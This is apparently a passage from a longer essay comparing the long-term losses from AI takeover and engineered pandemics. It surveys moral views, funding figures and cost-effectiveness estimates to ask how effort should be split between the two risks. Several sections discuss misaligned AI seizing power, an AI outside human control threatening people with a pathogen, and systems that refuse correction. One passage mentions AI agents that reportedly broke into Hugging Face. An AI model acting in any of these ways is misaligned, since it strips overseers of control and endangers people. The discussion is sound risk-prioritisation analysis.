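A tenth is probably far too high for pathogens, given the evidence that survivors could rebuild. If only one pandemic catastrophe in a thousand were permanent, the pathogen figure would be about 0.014% and the ratio at least 40 to 1, even without counting AI takeovers that most people survive. The comparison depends heavily on how likely such takeovers are and how likely recovery from a pandemic is, and the tournament's questions covered neither.

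## How much would be lost in each case

A pandemic and an AI takeover could both kill everyone, but a pandemic would leave forests, animals and empty cities, while a takeover would leave machines pursuing their own goals. If humans survived, they might be scattered foragers, comfortable dependants of an AI system, or subjects of a dictator who never died. How much would be lost in each case depends on how good the future would otherwise have been, and on what makes a future good.

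### The expected-loss formula

The expected long-term loss from a risk is

*L* = *p* × *q* × *s*,

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *q* is the probability that it is permanent if it happens, and *s* is the share of the future's value that a permanent catastrophe destroys. If the future is worth *V* on average without the catastrophe and *W* after it, then

*s* = 1 − *W*/*V*.

If the catastrophe leaves the universe empty, *s* is 100%, because an empty universe is worth nothing. If it leads to something worse than an empty universe, *s* is above 100%. If whoever replaces humanity does better than humanity would have done, *s* is negative. The formula leaves out the deaths in a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, so it measures only part of the harm a pandemic would do.

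Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover has a 3% chance of happening and an 80% chance of being permanent, and that a great pandemic has a 4% chance of happening and a 10% chance of being permanent. A permanent pandemic catastrophe destroys all of the future's value. If the AI systems build a civilisation worth a tenth of what humanity would have achieved, the expected losses are

- AI takeover: 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 2.16%
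- pandemic: 0.04 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.4%.

If the AI civilisation is instead worth nine tenths of what humanity would have achieved, the loss from takeover falls to 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24%, and the pandemic becomes the greater risk. In both versions, a permanent takeover is six times as likely as a permanent pandemic catastrophe, so the ranking changes when *s* for the takeover drops below one sixth.

### Successors after a pandemic

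Besides the species that might evolve to rebuild civilisation after us, MacAskill's essay for Forethought considers aliens. If no such species evolves, he thinks there is still about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part of the cosmos. If the chance of a new species is also 50%, the low end of his estimate, the chance that somebody replaces us is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

If the replacements were as good as we would have been, human extinction would destroy only 25% of the future's value. In the example, this would cut the pandemic's expected loss from 0.4% to 0.1%. MacAskill concludes that preventing extinction mainly affects who occupies our part of the universe. Preventing it is still worth doing for the long-term future unless the replacements would be much better than us. With the 75% figure, they would have to be more than a third better.

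The 75% is probably too high, because both chances depend on how readily intelligence evolves. If hundreds of millions of years passed on Earth without another technological species, such species would probably be rare elsewhere too. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence evolves easily, so that a replacement is certain, and an even chance that it almost never does. The chance of a replacement is then 50%.

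Scientists disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. On the "hard-steps" model, human-like intelligence required several steps that were each very improbable in the time available, so it should be extremely rare. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no such steps and that humans appeared when they did because the Earth's surface had only then become suitable. Even if the hard-steps model is right, a species descended from surviving mammals would not have to repeat the earliest steps, such as the origin of life.

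A new intelligent species would also have to survive its own dangers. Tonn (2007), in *Futures Sustainability*, compares the chance that humans avoid extinction with the chance that intelligent life re-evolves multiplied by the chance that it then survives. Human extinction would be preferable only if the product were larger. If the new species were as good at surviving as we are, the product could not be larger, because the species might never evolve. Tonn therefore considers humans the best bet for life on Earth.

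The loss also depends on the kind of disease. A pathogen that infected only humans would leave the other apes alive, whereas mirror bacteria that attacked animals and plants might leave no species likely to succeed us. In a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill cautions that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability.

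A permanent collapse would destroy nearly as much value as extinction if that value depends on how many people get to live. Ten million foragers with lifespans of 50 years would add up to 200 billion lives over a million years. Ten billion people with lifespans of 80 years would add up to 125 trillion over the same period, about 600 times as many, even if nobody left the Earth. The loss would look smaller to someone who cared mainly about how well a typical life went, since some of the foragers' lives might be good.

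### What AI systems would do with the future

An AI civilisation would plausibly prevent aliens from settling our part of the cosmos, as MacAskill notes, and it could prevent a new species from rising on Earth. If the AI civilisation had little value, nothing would then make up for the loss of humanity, which is a reason to think that extinction by AI would be worse than extinction by disease.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that this is far from obvious on total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of all beings regardless of species. A machine that wanted only to make paperclips might still feel satisfaction when it made one, much as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch. Consciousness may not be rare, since it may have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. AI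 systems trained largely on human writing would probably also absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

Humans spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, not on filling the universe with happy beings. Apart from having children, they create conscious beings mainly for their own purposes, such as food. The essay concludes that aligning AI with human preferences could be good or bad for total utilitarians, and that its value is plausibly close to neutral.

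However, not knowing whether something is good or bad does not make its expected value zero. Paul Christiano, whom the essay quotes, thinks misaligned AI might resemble an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising some equivalent of profit. Such a system might produce happiness only as a by-product, and *Better Futures* explains that by-products tend to be scarce. Somebody who wants as many books as possible, for example, will end up with far more than somebody who only wants to be well read. This counts against human-controlled futures too, but at least some humans care about the happiness of others for its own sake, and aligned AI would give them the means to promote it.

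Human control could also be bad for the AI systems themselves. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. If humans owned trillions of unhappy AI systems, *V* would be lower, so a takeover could destroy less.

### MacAskill's challenge to the case against takeover

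Many longtermists believe that most of what we do now will "wash out" over millions of years, and that extinction is the exception because it is permanent. They conclude that preventing extinction and AI takeover should come before trying to improve the future in other ways. In the second section of his essay, MacAskill argues that this reasoning does not support preventing AI takeover.

If AI systems disempowered or killed humanity, they would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Preventing a takeover would therefore change what kind of civilisation exists in the distant future, but would have little effect on whether one exists. Someone who thinks it is hopeless to predict which civilisations will be better cannot claim to know that preventing a takeover improves the long-term future. If they are willing to judge that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, they have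 no strong reason to refuse to judge, say, whether American or Chinese dominance this century would be better.

One reply is that any two human futures would be much more alike than a human future and an AI one. MacAskill answers that, even if so, human futures could still differ enormously in value. A stronger reply is that an AI civilisation might contain no conscious beings, in which case its value would be close to that of an empty universe, whatever its politics. But this reply requires confidence that the machines would not be conscious, which nobody can justify at present.

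MacAskill suspects that most readers will think an AI civilisation would be worse, and he does not argue that takeover would be harmless. He aims to show that takeover is one of several events that could permanently change the quality of the future. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

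Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 100² = 2,500.

If the events of this century moved the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%, the variance would fall by a third, to about 1,660. It would also fall by a third on average if there were a one in three chance that the century settled the outcome completely and a two in three chance that it changed nothing. We therefore cannot infer from MacAskill's estimate how likely full lock-in is, or whether the changes will be good or bad, since a secure and flourishing society would reduce the variance just as a permanent tyranny would.

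MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and does not derive it from a model. If he is right, extinction and AI disempowerment together account for less than a sixth of today's variance. That does not make pandemics more important relative to AI, because he expects AGI to bring about most of the other causes, which include institutions that AGI enforces, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space.

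### A low average for the futures we survive

MacAskill's view also depends on how good he expects the future to be if nothing goes badly wrong. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving, *S*, multiplied by the average value of the futures in which we survive, *F*. He measures *F* as a fraction of the best feasible future. To illustrate, he supposes an 80% chance of survival and a future only 10% as good as it could be, which he says is close to his own view. Removing all risk to survival would then gain

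0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%,

or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival. These figures compare the sizes of the two problems. MacAskill thinks progress on improving the future is probably harder to make.

The model treats extinction and misaligned AI takeover alike, as worth roughly nothing. MacAskill (2026), *Supplement*, defines survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. An AI takeover counts as a failure to survive only if the resulting civilisation would be nearly worthless, and MacAskill says in his essay on path dependence that this judgment needs a defence.

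A low *F* makes that judgment harder to defend, because the less value we expect from a human future, the less we would expect to lose in an AI takeover. If human futures average only 10% of the value of the best feasible one, replacing them with an AI civilisation worth 5% of the best would lose half of the value we could expect, not 95%.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view that takeover by a human dictator would be worse than takeover by AI, even though the dictator would share at least some human values. He argues, in what he calls a rough research note, that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can monitor them far more closely than anyone can monitor a child.

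But an AI system that seized power would probably be worse than the average AI system, so the average one is the wrong one to consider. Suppose we score people's values on a scale where the average person gets 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Suppose also that AI systems average 1 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 3 because we know so little about them. If scores follow a bell curve and only those who score below −2 seize power, the average human usurper scores about −2.4 and the average AI usurper about −3.6, even though AI systems have better values on average.

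Davidson doubts that the willingness to seize power depends so directly on how good one's goals are. Developers might succeed in giving a system decent goals but fail to make it accept correction. He expects humans who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed, and more capable than AI of torturing people out of sadism or revenge. MacAskill has the same worry about dictators. However, a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have fewer reasons to mistreat anyone.

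Davidson's optimism about AI relies heavily on the good behavior of early 2025 chatbots. He acknowledges that later systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward results, which could leave them with goals that are almost worthless from a human point of view. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are a reason to take this possibility seriously. In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. Neither side has much evidence about the AI systems or people that would take over.

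### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures could contain so much suffering that it would be better if nobody existed. Researchers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology could torture victims for far longer than a human lifetime. Even a human or AI ruler who was indifferent to suffering rather than cruel might create vast numbers of digital workers that felt pain, if pain made them work better.

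Threats are another possible cause. One power might threaten to create something that another finds abhorrent, such as suffering minds, to extract concessions. If the other side refused, the first might carry out the threat to protect its reputation. *Better Futures* warns that threats could make even a future of trade and compromise between different moral views worse than extinction. Dividing power among several parties would guard against a single sadist, but it would not remove the danger from threats.

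Even a small chance of permanent dystopia can dominate the expected loss. If a dystopia were ten times as bad as the future would otherwise have been good, *s* would be 1,100%. A 0.1% chance of permanent dystopia would then have the same expected loss as a 1.1% chance of permanent extinction with no successor. Nobody can say whether ten is the right number, or even how to compare extreme suffering with happiness, so the result depends heavily on a moral judgment.

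### How three ethical views rank the endings

The table ranks five permanent endings from 1 (worst) to 5 (least bad). It assumes that no other species or aliens replace humanity, that the AI civilisation is large and mostly happy but contains some suffering, and that most people in the dystopia have lives worse than death.

| Ending | Total | Person-affecting | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
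| Human-led dystopia | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extinction by disease | 2 | 2 (tied) | 5 |
| Collapse with survivors | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| AI takeover, all humans killed | 4 | 2 (tied) | 2 (tied) |
| AI takeover, humans live comfortably | 5 | 5 | 2 (tied) |

On the total view, the AI takeovers are least bad because a happy AI civilisation would preserve much of the future's value. If the AI civilisation were worthless and another species were likely to replace us, extinction by disease would be less bad than extinction by AI. The main objection to the total view is that it implies people are replaceable, so it could be acceptable for machines to kill everyone if the machines were happy enough. A defender can reply that killing people is wrong even when the consequences are good, but this concedes that the total view is not the whole of morality.

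Person-affecting views, in the form relevant here, consider only people who are alive now or soon will be. These people would lose as much if a virus killed them as if an AI system did, but an AI takeover that left them rich and healthy might do them little harm. Delaying AI could harm them a great deal. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* considers postponing a cure for ageing by a century, which would mean billions of early deaths, to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that cut would save 80 million lives on average. The trade makes sense only to someone who also cares about future generations or about the human species for its own sake.

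The main objection to person-affecting views concerns people who do not exist yet. Almost any large choice made today changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. The people born into a dystopia three centuries from now would never have existed without it, so it is hard to explain on a strict person-affecting view why creating the dystopia wrongs them. On such a view, the dystopia ranks worst only because people alive today would suffer in it too.

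Suffering-focused views prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. Extinction by disease would be horrible for those who died, but it would end human suffering. By contrast, even a mostly happy AI civilisation could contain more total suffering than the Earth ever has. On these views, the possibility of a successor species makes extinction worse, because its members could suffer too. The main objection is that these views seem to imply that we should painlessly end all life, however happy. Many supporters reject that conclusion because they also value people's wishes or believe that killing is wrong. They can therefore oppose extinction and still think that preventing a cruel, permanent dictatorship matters more.

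## How to divide effort between AI and biological risks

A donor with a million dollars can reduce either risk by only a small share. The choice depends on how large that share is for each risk and how much expected loss it represents. The same is true for a government allocating a budget or a graduate choosing a career.

### The break-even condition

Let *L*_A be the expected long-term loss from AI and *L*_B the expected long-term loss from pandemics. Let *f*_A and *f*_B be the shares of those losses that an extra dollar would remove. The dollar saves *f*_A × *L*_A if it goes to AI and *f*_B × *L*_B if it goes to biology, so biological work is the better choice when

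*f*_B / *f*_A > *L*_A / *L*_B.

If AI risk is three times as large as biological risk, spending a dollar on biological work still reduces more risk when it removes more than three times as large a share of biological risk as it would of AI risk. The relative importance of the two risks sets this threshold, while tractability and neglectedness determine the share of each risk that a dollar removes.

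Suppose $100 million would remove 0.1% of AI risk. The table shows how much biological risk the same money would have to remove to be equally valuable under each forecast.

| Forecast | AI risk ÷ biological risk | Share of biological risk that $100 million must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, a tenth of humanity dies | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, extinction | 2.4 | 0.24% |
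| Fodor, extinction | 2.5 | 0.25% |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 3 | 0.3% |
| Tournament specialists, extinction | 3 | 0.3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction | 32 | 3.2% |

These ratios hold only if both catastrophes would destroy the same amount of value. If an AI takeover would destroy only half as much as a pandemic, every figure in the last column halves.

Forecasters have spent months estimating the size of the risks, but there is far less evidence about how spending affects them. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) knew of no quantitative assessment of how much US health-security spending, then almost $13 billion a year, had reduced the chance of an attack or a pandemic.

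### Money and staff

By most measures, biosecurity is a much larger field than work on AI risks. According to 80,000 Hours, US spending on biodefence grew from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, and a 2024 estimate put worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks at around $130 billion. Little of this is aimed at the worst pandemics. Gregory Lewis, who contributed to the 80,000 Hours profile, once estimated that the world spends the equivalent of about $1 billion a year on reducing catastrophic biological risk, mostly through work whose main purpose is something else.

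*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that AI safety received about $9 million in 2017. The figures that *AI safety funder bulletin* gives for 11 funders add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, whose giving is expected to rise from $400 million to $1 billion. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and whose AI programme also covers biosecurity.

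To see how this growth affects neglectedness, suppose that each doubling of a field's budget removes the same share of its risk. The share that the next dollar removes is then inversely proportional to the budget. If AI risk is three times as large, the two problems are equally tractable and biology has Lewis's $1 billion, the next dollar does

- 3 / 0.55 ≈ 5.5 times as much good in AI at the 2025 budget
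- 3 / 1.8 ≈ 1.7 times as much at the 2026 budget.

In 2025, biological work would have had to be 5.5 times as tractable as AI work to deserve priority, but in 2026 it needs to be only 1.7 times as tractable. Including what AI companies and governments spend on safety would lower this threshold further. But if all $130 billion of outbreak spending counted as work on the worst pandemics, biological work would need to be more than 200 times as tractable. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much ordinary public health work would help in the worst pandemics.

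The AI safety workforce is growing more slowly than its funding. By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Donors gave about $500,000 per worker in 2025, and would give $1.6 million per worker in 2026 if the workforce stayed the same size. Skilled people may therefore now be scarcer than money. Biosecurity employs more people, but 80,000 Hours says relatively few of them work specifically on catastrophic risks.

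*AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the big funders behind the new money, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have worked in the field for a long time. A change of mind at Coefficient Giving could therefore make AI safety much more neglected again.

### How forecasters and funders would divide the money

The 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants to divide three sets of resources among the major risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and specialists both gave AI the largest share of each, except that superforecasters' final answers about the $50 billion put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

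Hadshar suggests that the forecasters considered AI underfunded at the margin, even if they thought it deserved less in total than nuclear risk. The wording may also have mattered, because the $10,000 question was about existential risk, where superforecasters considered AI the greater danger, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, where they considered nuclear weapons the greater danger. These answers date from 2022, so we can't infer from them where the same people would send $10,000 after the growth in AI funding.

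80,000 Hours guesses that pandemics are somewhat less pressing than AI, but probably not massively so. It thinks that AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe and that AI safety is more neglected, while biosecurity has better-established science and more agreement about what to do. Its judgement about neglectedness compares whole fields, and AI safety may no longer be more neglected if the comparison is with Lewis's $1 billion instead.

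Large funders differ in how far they specialise. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances, gives most of its money to reducing existential risk from AI. Coefficient Giving funds about a dozen causes, including AI safety, and has a biosecurity team.

### The case for AI first

The first argument for putting more effort into AI is that it carries the larger permanent risk, but timing may matter just as much. Suppose AI and pandemics each carry a 3% existential risk over the next 75 years, with all of the AI risk falling in the first 15 years and the biological risk spread evenly. Over those 15 years, the AI risk is 3% and the biological risk is 0.6%. Work that has an effect only during that period could therefore address five times as much risk by focusing on AI, even though the 75-year totals are equal. Donors could turn to biological risk afterwards.

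Some decisions about AI may also come only once. If the first country or company to build AGI could use its lead to secure lasting power, people would have to settle who controls the system, and under what law, before it was built. By contrast, if no pandemic comes first, a government that doesn't stockpile enough respirators this decade can usually buy them in the next.

This argument is strongest if the crucial period is close but still far enough away for research to finish in time. 80,000 Hours also notes that AI safety has several competing approaches and little consensus, so money may go to work that doesn't help. A large *L*_A cannot make up for an *f*_A near zero. Someone who thinks that nobody knows how to make AI safer should spend on finding out how, or on slowing AI development, before concluding that AI comes first.

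### The case for biological work

Donors and governments can already fund measures against biological risks. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, estimate that reusable respirators for essential workers worldwide would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. Sequencing the genetic material in wastewater could reveal an outbreak before anyone noticed symptoms. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen buyers as well as orders. All three measures would also help against less extreme outbreaks.

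Some of these measures are expensive for a private donor. The respirators would cost $2.5 billion a year, more than all the AI safety giving expected in 2026. A million dollars would buy about 20,000 of them at $50 each. A donor may achieve more by funding the engineering, or by funding advocacy to persuade governments to buy them.

Biological defences could also protect people from AI. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI system outside human control could use a pathogen to threaten or weaken humanity, and would need relatively few resources to do so. Suppose that AI risk is three times as large as biological risk, that a fifth of it involves pathogens, and that biological defences work equally well against both. Biological work then wins when

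*f*_B / *f*_A > 3 / (1 + 0.2 × 3) ≈ 1.9,

instead of 3. An AI system that found this route closed might choose another, however, so the true threshold is probably somewhere between 1.9 and 3.

### The price of a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, and keeping them there for a century, at about $250 billion. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that they would cut extinction risk by only 1% of its level, because an attacker aiming for extinction would probably try to defeat medical defences. They calculated

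cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of extinctions in a century, *L* the life-years lost and *R* the share of risk removed. They put *L* at about 10¹⁶, which is ten billion people alive at any time for a little over a million years. If *N* is 0.02, the cost is

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) ≈ $0.13.

They used three methods to estimate *N*. The first took answers from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey. The second multiplied the chance of a pandemic from risky laboratory research by a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would be existential, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past wars and attacks to events that kill more than five billion people, and assumed a tenth of those would end in extinction.

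Thorstad recalculates these costs, assuming instead that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction from all causes every century and that the $250 billion reduces biological risk only in the present century.

| Basis for the risk | Cost per life-year, Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Cost after Thorstad's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31 to $1,600 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
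| Past wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

Thorstad's upper figure for the survey is $1,000 because he uses a lowest risk of 0.5%, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 0.05%. The table follows Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

After Thorstad's changes, none of the estimates is lower than the roughly $100 per life-year that he attributes to the best global health charities. Those based on the survey and on past wars still meet the standard of $100,000 per year of healthy life that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite for rich countries. Their programme would also prevent ordinary pandemics, a benefit not included in these estimates.

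Population decline would reduce the benefit further. Thorstad cites the economists Geruso and Spears, who project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Thirty billion lives of 80 years add up to 2.4 × 10¹² life-years, about 4,000 times fewer than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume. Their lowest cost per life-year would rise from 13 cents to about $520, even without any background risk. Both the projection and their assumption of a constant population of ten billion for a million years are uncertain.

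Background risk does not affect the ranking of AI and pandemics, but it does affect how both compare with malaria or poverty. If AI carried a 6% risk this century and $250 billion removed 1% of it, saving a life-year would cost about $83 after Thorstad's changes, slightly less than the global health benchmark.

### Whether the danger will pass

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad explains why a high risk does not make prevention more valuable. Suppose that every century of human life is worth *v* and carries an extinction risk *r*. Someone who survives this century can expect a future worth *v*/*r*, counting the present century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth

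*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The *r* cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%.

The result changes if humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety anyway. Muñoz Morán's technical report *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends this kind of model to other patterns of risk and growth, to test when reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

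Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would reduce risk enough. He sets aside whether AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is a large gap for anyone comparing AI with pandemics, because many people who prioritise AI expect it to transform all the other risks.

If AI brought lasting safety, preventing a pandemic before then would also become much more valuable, because humanity would then have a long future. But only work on AI could make that safety more likely. Anyone who relies on AI to end the time of perils also has to explain how people would stop an authority powerful enough to do this from becoming a permanent dictatorship.

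### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Under the lowest laboratory estimate, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's programme would cost $250 billion and have about a one in 60 million chance of preventing extinction. Their formula still gives a cost of only $1,600 per life-year, because it counts so many future lives. *High risk, low reward* mentions the worry, known as fanaticism, that such reasoning gives too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

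Bostrom assumes that 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, so he values a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, at 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this cut is larger than it sounds. Humanity would need to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million in every century to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving the billion years that Bostrom assumes.

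The case for working on either risk doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities. If AI carries a 3% risk of catastrophe and a programme removes 1% of that risk, the programme has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is the kind of chance people insure against. An individual donor changes the odds far less, but the same is true of an individual voter in an election. Relying on tiny probabilities is a more serious problem for arguments that multiply a minute chance of influencing AI by trillions of years of lock-in. Anyone who accepts such an argument for AI would have to accept it for any other project with an even smaller chance of an even larger gain.

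### A case that does not need the distant future

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the longtermist argument goes too far. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, governments should impose extreme hardship on people alive today for even a tiny reduction in risk. For example, they might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies. Voters would not accept this, so the paper uses the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that the US government applies to road safety.

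They propose spending up to $400 billion over a decade on reducing the risks from pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They judge that this would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. On average it would save about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is

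$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if future people count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic, which would make the programme several times more worthwhile.

Their result depends on how much the programme reduces the risk, a figure they defend as plausible but do not derive. To break even, the programme has to reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. They put the risk over the decade at 1.85%, so this is about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove about a third of it.

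The costs in the paper's footnotes add up to $319.6 billion. About $300 billion of that is for pandemics, including a detection network, and up to $10 billion is for AI, even though AI accounts for more than half of the risk the paper initially assumes. By the paper's own method, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, while the biological spending would have to cut it by about 0.05 percentage points.

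Spending on biological risks can be justified without relying on preventing the worst catastrophe, although the preceding argument looks strong for AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they would pay for themselves without any forecast of an unprecedented event. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because there is no past AI disaster from which to estimate the cost or frequency.

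Some protection would still depend on concern for the distant future. For example, refuges that help survivors rebuild civilisation would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to pay.

### Dividing a budget

If each doubling of a budget removes the same share of risk and the two fields are equally tractable, a funder who controls both budgets should divide the money in proportion to the risks. A combined $2.8 billion would then be split as follows:

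- at a ratio of 1.2 to 1, about $1.5 billion for AI and $1.3 billion for biology
- at 3 to 1, $2.1 billion and $0.7 billion
- at 32 to 1, $2.7 billion and less than $0.1 billion.

Even someone who strongly believes that AI is the greater risk would therefore still put some money into biology. Based on Lewis's estimate for biology, the actual split in 2026 is about $1.8 billion to $1 billion, which falls between the first two cases.

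Diminishing returns give small donors much less reason than large funders to split their giving. A thousand dollars will not noticeably change the returns in either field, so donors who want to maximize expected good should give it all to the option they expect to do more good. Uncertainty about which option is better does not change this, unless they also want to reduce the risk of achieving nothing. Large funders have another reason to support both fields, because a field that loses its staff when funding runs out cannot quickly replace them if forecasts change.

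For people choosing careers, personal fit can outweigh the difference between the causes. Suppose an average worker does twice as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. A microbiologist who would be three times as productive as the average worker in biosecurity, but average in AI safety, would do 1.5 times as much good by choosing biosecurity. Some people do not have to choose. 80,000 Hours notes that similar policy skills are useful in both fields, and an official who writes rules for AI models that can help design pathogens works on both risks at once.
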